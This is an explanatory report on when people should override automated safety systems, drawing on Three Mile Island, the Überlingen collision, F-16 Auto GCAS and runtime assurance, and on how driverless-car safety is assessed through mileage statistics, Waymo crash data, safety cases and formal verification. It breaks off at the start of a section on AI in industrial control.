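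The official inquiry, in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open. A rough calculation agrees. The system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, or 320 a minute. The emergency pumps could supply about three times that, but after the operators turned them down, they supplied less than a third of it. (The leak would have been faster at a higher pressure, so the real margin was smaller.)

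The metal casing failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, but the Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor.

Another crew had already made the same mistake, so it is hard to blame only the operators at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. Engineers and a regulator wrote warnings about what might happen next time, but nobody gave clear instructions to the companies that ran such plants.

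The operators at Three Mile Island had about two hours to act before the water fell below the top of the core. That was enough time, but they misunderstood the problem throughout.

### Überlingen: a controller and a computer disagree

Airliners carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without equipment on the ground. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic, and if the danger grows it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one crew should climb and the other descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

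On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: traffic warning | TCAS: traffic warning |
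| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | – |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend |
| 21:34:58 | – | Pilot starts down |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS: descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | – | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: climb faster | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

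The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb". The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his direct telephone lines and a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried eleven times to phone him.

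Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

Either TCAS or the controller must therefore take priority, and the case for TCAS is strong in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It could give both crews coordinated instructions at once, while the controller had instructed only one of them. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so he could not have seen the Boeing descending until 21:35:12. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

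TCAS was less effective when a crew disobeyed it. It could reverse its instructions during a manoeuvre, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending close together. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's analysis, the modified system would have issued a reversal, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

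### The rule on obeying TCAS

The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule. Their flight manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Guidance from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. BFU considered this freedom incompatible with how TCAS works, because each crew must be able to rely on the other to follow its instruction. A pilot also has no better information at that moment than TCAS does.

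In October 2002, three months after the collision, the investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says. ICAO has since made this the international procedure. In 2004 the investigators also proposed that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. Pilots could still decline to follow an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, a crew whose aircraft cannot safely climb any further may decline to climb, but it should not descend into the space the other aircraft is using.

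The rule did not end the problem. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces a summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision near Bern in June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A controller's instructions are hard to ignore, especially for pilots who follow them all day and may never have had a real TCAS advisory.

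### When an override does more harm than good

Both accidents show a difficulty with the rule that people should override a machine only when it is wrong. People have to decide whether it is wrong, and they make mistakes too. If the machine is usually right, even a low rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh the useful ones.

Let p be the share of activations in which the machine is wrong, c the share of those that people correct, and f the share of correct activations that people override by mistake. If a mistake does equal harm either way, allowing overrides helps only when:

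**p × c > (1 − p) × f**

The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 activations of an automatic safety system, with people correcting 90 per cent of its errors:

| Situation | Machine wrong | People override by mistake | Errors corrected | Correct actions undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable machine | 1% | 5% of correct actions | 9 | About 50 |
| Less reliable machine | 10% | 5% of correct actions | 90 | 45 |
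| Reliable machine, better displays | 1% | 0.5% of correct actions | 9 | About 5 |

With the reliable machine, people do more than five times as much harm as good, even though they are right 95 per cent of the time when the machine is right. The same people do much more good than harm with a less reliable machine. In the 737 MAX crashes, MCAS was acting on a false reading, so stopping it could only have helped the pilots.

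The last row is encouraging because it suggests that a company can sometimes keep the override and improve what the operator sees. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's actual position might have done more good than a lock on the pump controls. But operators need time to read a better display. At Überlingen, the crews had about 35 seconds between the TCAS advisories and the collision, which was too little time to check whether the advisory or the controller's instruction was better.

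### Thirty minutes without operator action

Nuclear engineers respond to this problem partly by designing plants that do not need anyone to act quickly. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, safety systems should keep the plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the first indication that it needs protection, without relying on an operator to start them, turn them down or switch them off. Some designs elsewhere have used shorter periods of around ten minutes.

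The rule requires designers to ensure that the plant can run for at least half an hour before it needs a person to act, which sets a minimum for the time available in the timing inequality. It is not absolute, since ONR also considers some actions that operators may take earlier. It works well for a reactor because pumps and valves can keep the plant safe while people think, but a driver or a grid operator cannot count on having half an hour.

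The rule limits what designers may rely on but does not restrict what operators may do. The emergency injection at Three Mile Island would have protected the core without any help. The operators interfered less than five minutes into the accident, although the design did not need them to act, and their interference led to the core damage. A plant that meets the 30-minute standard could still suffer the same mistake unless its procedures or controls discourage early interference.

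One way to do this would be to block the operators from reducing the injection while the instruments indicate boiling. Pressure and temperature together show whether water is close to boiling, so the block would not depend on the pressuriser level, which was misleading at Three Mile Island. The falling pressure there should have warned the crew of a leak. The block would have to allow for a faulty sensor, though, and for the damage that overfilling can do.

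Half an hour may also not be enough for people to understand what is happening. The crew at Three Mile Island took 2 hours and 22 minutes to close the backup valve. The time helps only if operators use it to look for evidence against their first explanation.

### Runtime assurance step by step

A nuclear plant's safety systems start when a measurement passes a limit. Cars, aircraft and robots need something more flexible, because whether a given speed or height is dangerous depends on what is ahead. Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over automatically when a complex one nears a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s and the computer scientist Lui Sha described in an influential article in 2001. It works as follows:

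1. The complex controller proposes a command. It may perform very well, but engineers cannot prove that it is always safe, for example because it is a neural network.
2. A monitor predicts what state the command would put the system in.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with a safety boundary. Engineers place this boundary far enough from the danger for the simple controller still to recover.
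4. If the predicted state is inside the boundary, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the simple controller.
5. The simple controller carries out a recovery, such as braking.
6. Once the system is well inside the boundary, the complex controller gets control back. The margin for returning control should be wider than the margin for taking it, or control could pass back and forth several times a second.

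*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching rule mathematically. In words, it is:

**command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the simple controller's command**

Suppose a warehouse robot moves towards a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half-second, in which time the robot travels 2 metres:

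| Distance to the wall | Distance after another half-second | Needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 7 m | 4 m | Continue |
| 7 m | 5 m | 4 m | Continue |
| 5 m | 3 m | 4 m | Brake now |

The robot starts braking 5 metres from the wall and stops 1 metre short of it. If the monitor had waited until the next check, the robot would have hit the wall however hard it braked.

The main advantage is that engineers can concentrate their proofs on the simple parts. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the simple controller and the switching module in advance and leave the complex controller uncertified. The company can then replace the complex controller with a better one without proving the whole robot safe again.

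Sometimes even the backup is too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. Such a design can keep the last recovery plan that passed its checks and use it if a new command would leave no safe way to recover. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

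### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force already uses runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map and takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its simple controller as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system then returns control to the pilot.

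Earlier systems on fighters only warned the pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that warnings could not reduce crashes much further because they depended on the pilot to respond. Some pilots cannot respond because tight turns can drain blood from the brain and make them pass out. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out this way over Nevada. The automatic system, Auto GCAS, took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground for one and 4,000 for the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force's safety centre said they would have been too late by themselves.

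The system entered service in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flights into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Both organisations helped to develop Auto GCAS, so independent figures would be welcome, but the rescue of an unconscious pilot is strong evidence that the system works.

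A count of rescues does not include the times when a safety system intervenes needlessly. Auto GCAS limits needless interventions by acting very late, when a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so. Air Force Magazine reports that the system's first rescue, during a steep diving attack, came a split second before impact. Waiting this long leaves the manoeuvre almost no room for error.

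### Where runtime assurance stops working

The warehouse robot is safe only if its engineers know how far from the wall it must start braking. A wet floor that halves its braking force doubles its stopping distance from 4 metres to 8. If the monitor is still set for 4 metres, the robot starts braking 5 metres from the wall and hits it.

Some boundaries are hard to define even with perfect measurements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing designs mostly guard against immediate dangers, such as collisions. A driverless car can avoid every collision and still accept a route that takes it into a restricted area or leaves it unable to finish the trip.

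The sensors have to be right as well. If the robot's sensor reads 2 metres too far, the monitor brakes the robot 3 metres from the wall instead of 5, which is too late. MCAS acted on a bad sensor reading in the same way, and a controller that switched Spain's shunt reactors automatically could do so too. Adding a second sensor of the same kind may not help, because both can share a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, the software that works out what is around the vehicle. It gives the risk of shared faults as a reason to combine different algorithms or types of sensor, particularly when the complex part uses machine learning.

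Finally, the simple controller needs a safe fallback action. For a fighter heading towards the ground, pulling up is nearly always better than carrying on. Braking is a good fallback for a robot in an empty warehouse but can cause a crash on a motorway. Runtime assurance therefore suits dangers that engineers can describe in advance and escape in a standard way. It protects much less well when several things break at once in a combination nobody planned for.

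### Qantas 32 and the case for keeping the override

People who want to keep human override argue that designers cannot foresee every situation. Qantas Flight 32 is one of their best examples. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes significant damage to the structure and systems. Debris had pierced the wing and cut bundles of wiring. The crew dealt with many failures and returned safely to Singapore with 440 passengers.

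The aircraft's computer displayed one fault message after another, each with actions for the crew to take. Several concerned the fuel system. According to NYCAviation, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they did not know whether the system was still sound. They could see on a display that the left wing was leaking. They also struggled to work out how much runway they needed because so many systems had failed, but eventually found that the runway was long enough.

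This is a good example of judgement, but less clearly an example of defying a machine. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators praised the crew for working "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". The autopilot remained available after the engine burst. The crew chose not to move fuel as a screen suggested, so they did not have to take control from an automated system. Nobody can know whether moving the fuel would have caused harm.

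The example still shows a weakness in strict automation. A program that transfers fuel to balance the wings relies on the pipes being intact. The pilots could doubt that they were, because they knew that an engine had exploded next to the pipes. Designers who had thought of a leak could write a monitor to check for one, but writing a monitor for every pattern of damage that a burst engine can cause would be much harder.

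Three Mile Island also offers some support for keeping the override. The emergency pumps could replace the lost water, but someone still had to close the backup valve to stop the leak. One operator testified that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. A control room designed to stop operators from cutting off the emergency water would still have needed to let them close that valve.

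The time available explains much of the difference between Qantas 32 and Überlingen. The Qantas crew could inspect the damage, discuss each message and change their minds. The Tupolev's crew had about 35 seconds, and their guess affected another aircraft, whose instructions they could not hear. But speed alone does not justify giving an automatic system priority over people, since MCAS acted within seconds and was wrong. A system should have priority only if its sensors and fallback are good enough.

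Designers can usually limit override without removing it. Auto GCAS works without any action by the pilot, but Defence Blog reports that the pilot can still override it. Pilots may refuse a TCAS climb that would endanger their aircraft. In a nuclear plant, operators could start the emergency injection whenever they wanted, but could reduce it early only after a second person confirmed from separate instruments that the core had enough water. Confirmation would take a minute or two, so engineers would have to check that the plant could tolerate the delay if the pumps really were about to overfill the system.

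## Proving a driverless car safe: why assurance is harder than for ordinary software

A company that removes the driver from a car loses the person most likely to catch the software's mistakes. It therefore needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that the car is acceptably safe and secure. Test driving alone cannot provide enough. Even a car that never kills anyone would have to travel about 275 million miles to show that it is no deadlier than the average human driver. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Their record is strong evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it is too little to settle whether they kill fewer. Engineers also rely on layers of protection, written safety cases and mathematical proofs, but each has gaps too.

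### The mileage formula

American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

Suppose a car is exactly as deadly as the average human driver. It could still cover many miles without killing anyone, by luck, but the chance of this shrinks with every mile. Once the chance has fallen to 5 per cent, a statistician can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the car's true rate is no higher than the human one. The distance at which this happens is very nearly:

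**miles needed without a death = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ deaths per mile**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is about 3, and 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles. The cars have to drive as far as human drivers would, on average, in killing three people. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

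One death during the test raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for more ambitious claims, all at 95 per cent confidence:

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (with no failures) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
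| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate* | 11 billion | 161 million |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure their rate about 70 times as fast. Smaller improvements are harder to detect. If driverless cars were only 5 per cent less deadly than human drivers, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it.

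### Failure rates too low to test

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), had reached a bleaker conclusion about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, or about once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the program, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

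At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is one per 3.7 million hours, so the aircraft requirement is about 2,700 times as strict. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore collect useful evidence about deaths within a few years, but test flights cannot provide equivalent evidence for flight software before it enters service.

Butler and Finelli also tested whether programmers could predict a finished program's reliability by extending the trend they see while debugging, when each fix makes the next bug take longer to appear. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

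A program that receives one input a month, and that testers can run ten times a second, would be an exception, needing only 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. But a flight control program takes at least ten inputs a second, and a driverless car also has to respond continuously. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

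A safety researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. No company builds a car without precautions, so the researcher asks how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. For an invented example, suppose that a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 3. It then drives 100 million miles without a death:

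| Confidence beforehand that the car is good | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% |

Someone who already had good reason to trust the car will find the same miles persuasive, while a sceptic will remain close to undecided. Accounting for prior trust is more realistic than starting from nothing, but it makes the result depend on the design evidence, which is harder to quantify than crashes. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove either way.

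### What the robotaxi record supports

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered an earlier period, did not include Atlanta and had not yet been peer reviewed.

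| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes that people would normally report to the police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% fewer | – |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |
| Fatal crashes | Not listed separately | None |

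The main problem in comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is that Waymo had to report almost any contact, even a scrape, while many human crashes go unreported. To allow for this, Waymo concentrated on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raised the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars met this standard. The judgement is subjective, but it is reassuring that such different methods agree so closely on injuries.

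Waymo and the IIHS agree less well on how dangerous human drivers are. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, while the IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's cars have about half as many injury crashes per mile. Waymo's own count is 0.67 per million miles, which includes minor injuries that nobody would report.

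Part of the difference is that robotaxis often drive empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

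There is much less evidence on deaths. On the streets that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate would produce about one fatal crash over the study's 50 million miles, so having none shows very little. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would produce about six fatal crashes, while the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used would produce about three deaths. With numbers this small, one or two crashes can change the conclusion. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths.

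It is not always obvious which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in which another car hit a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but can include deaths the robotaxi could not have prevented.

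Waymo also has indirect evidence from reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replacing one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it tests the software only on crashes that people cause, and a robotaxi may also kill someone in a way that a human driver would not.

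Outside experts mostly accept the injury figures but question how widely they apply. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues add that a car can be safer than the average driver without being safe, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

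The results also don't show whether other companies' cars are safe, and most of those companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin. It also cites a TechCrunch report that Waymo and Zoox cars injured dozens of test drivers last year, many of them through sudden braking. Waymo's comparison excludes those injuries because it covers only cars without a driver.

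### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles span multiple versions of its software. The company pools all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. Safety researchers often do the same when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is fine for judging the service's record so far, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust a newly installed version.

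In the strictest view, each update resets the mileage count to zero. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or roughly 17 million a month. At that rate, one version would have to run unchanged for about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. No company would, or should, leave known faults uncorrected for that long to finish a statistical test.

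A change in safety shows up sooner in injury crashes. At Waymo's current rate, 17 million miles produce about 11 injury crashes, so an update that doubled the rate would probably be noticeable within a month or two. Serious injuries are so rare in Waymo's cars that a doubling of their rate could take years to show up. Miles driven before the update still count as partial evidence, because most of the car is unchanged. But engineers have to argue that the update did not affect anything else, and they cannot establish that from a crash count.

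Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates the difficulty. Some of its cars slowed or stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. Waymo had installed a fix across its fleet by November 2025. In autumn 2026, the regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars because most of the violations it knew of had happened after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

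A driver who illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so these mistakes hardly affect a crash rate. A company can have excellent injury figures while its cars repeatedly do something that will eventually kill a child. Software may not be the only cause of these mistakes, since in at least one case the car relied on a wrong answer from a remote agent.

Teoh and colleagues want regulators to collect mileage from every company by month and location. Adding the software version would also let outsiders check updates. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives. This approach suits driverless cars because their most important safety data exist only after people start using them.

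### How it differs from ordinary software

A computer that controls something physical has to meet a higher standard than a payroll program does. A clerk can correct a wrong payslip the next month, so nobody needs to prove that a payroll program fails less than once in 10 billion hours, and testing couldn't prove it anyway. Several features of physical control also make the higher standard harder to reach.

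A driverless car's environment is open-ended. A payroll program can reject any entry that is not a number, but a car has to respond to whatever is in front of it. Zoox recalled more than a hundred cars in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, and Waymo issued a recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes another Waymo recall, for cars that drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Engineers can add tests for each of these situations, but they cannot know how many others they have missed.

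The program also has to work from imperfect sensors. A database normally returns the number stored in it, but a camera or radar reading may or may not mean there is an obstacle. Software that brakes for every faint signal will sometimes brake when nothing is there, risking a collision with the car behind, but if it ignores faint signals, it may fail to brake for a person. Better sensors reduce both errors, but with any given sensor, reducing one usually increases the other.

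Physical processes are continuous, and engineers can check most of their behaviour only through a model. For example, a simple model of a water main may track the flow and the average pressure, and predict that a valve can safely close in one second. A program that closes the valve in one second would do what its designers intended and pass every test against the model. But in the real pipe, stopping the water that fast sends a pressure wave back along it, which can burst a joint.

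A driverless car's software has to respond correctly and on time. A payroll run that finishes an hour late still produces the right wages, but a car at 25 mph covers 11 metres a second, so a correct braking command that arrives half a second late makes the car stop 5.6 metres further on. Engineers therefore have to show that the slowest response, not just the average, is fast enough, including when the computer is busy with other tasks.

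Companies can't test driverless cars the way they often test websites, by giving a new version to a few users and waiting to see what breaks, because an injury can't be undone. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Industrial equipment, such as that in a substation, runs for decades and often cannot stop for patches, whereas a phone can install one overnight. If a refinery shuts down for maintenance every four years and someone discovers a security flaw a month after it restarts, the refinery may have to run with the flaw for almost four years. Robotaxis are easier to patch because they return to a depot regularly.

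Safety and security can also require opposite things. A bank locks an account after several wrong passwords, which stops thieves but annoys some customers. In a control room, the same rule could lock out an operator who mistypes a password while the pressure in a tank is rising. Patches cause a similar conflict, because the security team wants a patch installed today but the safety team has evidence only for the version already running.

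Some ordinary programs, such as trading systems with strict deadlines, have one or two of these problems, but a driverless car has nearly all of them at once.

### When layers of protection fail together

Engineers rarely try to make one component reliable enough by itself. They put several barriers between a fault and an accident, and multiply the chances that each will fail. Suppose that the pressure control in a chemical plant develops a dangerous fault once every 10 years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, then:

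**years between accidents = years between faults ÷ (chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails)**

This gives 10 ÷ (1/10 × 1/100), or one accident in 10,000 years. Two mediocre barriers appear to make the plant extremely safe, and the estimate doesn't require 10,000 years of testing.

But suppose that the control, the alarm and the shutdown system all use the same pressure sensor, and that the fault is a sensor stuck at a normal reading. The alarm stays silent and the shutdown system does nothing. Every fault then leads to an accident, and the plant has one every 10 years. Real plants mostly fall somewhere in between:

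| Share of faults that also disable both barriers | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 5,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | About 910 years |
| 1 in 10 | About 99 years |
| All | 10 years |

A shared cause present in only 1 per cent of faults removes nine-tenths of the protection. Improving the shutdown system so that it failed 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 would extend the 910 years only to about 990. Fitting a second, different sensor would probably extend it far more.

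The share of common failures is also the hardest number to measure. A plant with one dangerous fault every 10 years would have the 1-in-100 case only about once in 1,000 years. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with software. Some designers have separate teams write versions of a program and then take a vote among the outputs, assuming that the teams will not all make the same mistake. But two teams may well misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Butler and Finelli call the assumption problematic and argue that no experiment could confirm it at the reliability that aircraft need.

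The San Francisco power cut was a common cause of this kind. It both confused Waymo's cars and overloaded the remote agents who were their second layer of protection.

Multiplying probabilities is even less suitable for deliberate attacks like the one in Saudi Arabia, because an intruder does not have to wait for two unlikely failures to coincide.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo says it assesses every new release against set criteria, and that its safety case explains why this process is adequate. Waymo uses the crash statistics afterwards to check that the process worked.

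A case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car can safely cross a junction whose traffic lights have failed. This could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The car recognises that the lights are off. The evidence might be recordings of dark signals at different times of day.
2. It gives way correctly. The evidence might be simulations and trials on a closed track.
3. If it is unsure, a remote agent answers quickly. The evidence might be a year of response times.

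Writing the claims down lets a critic see which is weakest, in this case the third. A year of excellent response times could be worthless as evidence of performance during a citywide power cut, because no day in that year resembled one. An independent reviewer might have asked how many cars could need an answer at the same time.

A safety case cannot cover a question that nobody thought to ask, and it cannot make weak evidence strong. Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX was a similar kind of argument, and it relied on simulator sessions that left out the alarms. The company that wants to sell the product usually also writes the safety case, so it has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once it has enough.

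Measurements from testing can still be part of a safety case. Ashmore warns that where engineers can measure the reliability of software, merely following a standard may lead them to miss chances to reduce risk. Injury rates can already provide such evidence for a robotaxi, but claims about deaths will have to rely on the rest of the safety case for some time.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of one, always has a stated property. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, while testing can only sample the situations a program may encounter.

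For the controller of an ordinary traffic light, the property to prove is that two crossing roads never get a green light together. The controller has a small number of states, such as "north–south green, east–west red", and a small number of events that move it from one state to another, such as a timer running out. A computer can follow every possible event from every state it reaches. If none of those states gives both roads a green light, the property holds for any sequence of events, however long or unlikely, which testers could not establish even by watching the junction for years.

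The proof does not cover the wiring, so if an electrician connects the lamps the wrong way round, both roads can get a green light while the controller is in a safe state. The proof also does not guarantee that engineers chose the right property to prove. They could have correctly proved that MCAS always pushed the nose down when its sensor reported a high angle of attack, and the aircraft would still have crashed, because the dangerous behaviour was in the specification.

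Driverless cars are harder to prove safe than traffic lights because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera image, whereas engineers can state precisely what "both lights are green" means. Engineers can prove that a car brakes whenever its software reports a pedestrian ahead, but they still need testing to find out how often the software misses one. Runtime assurance helps because they only have to prove a simple backup controller safe, but that controller also needs the pedestrian's location.

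Engineers can sometimes check an assumption while the system is running. Many traffic signals have a separate device that measures the voltage at the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects conflicting greens. It would catch the electrician's mistake without any information about the controller's program. A car can check its brakes in a similar way by comparing its actual deceleration with the deceleration assumed in the proof. But no equivalent measurement can reveal a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed.

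## AI in industrial control: what is deployed and what laws and guidance require

Machine learning already steers robotaxis, but in power grids, waterworks and factories it is mostly used to detect faults and advise people. Simpler automation still does most of the opening and closing of breakers and valves. Nine security agencies advise companies to keep a way of running their plants without AI, but the advice is not binding. The European Union will require a stop function for high-risk AI in infrastructure from December 2027. Montana's legislature removed a similar requirement from its law before passing it, and a California bill that would have required people to approve an AI system's actions stalled in August 2026. None of these texts limits how long an override may take.

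### Where AI acts and where it only advises

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency published on 3 December 2025 with Australia's ASD and seven other agencies, sets out where AI fits in an industrial plant. It uses the Purdue model, a common way of sorting a company's equipment into levels:

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
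|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models |
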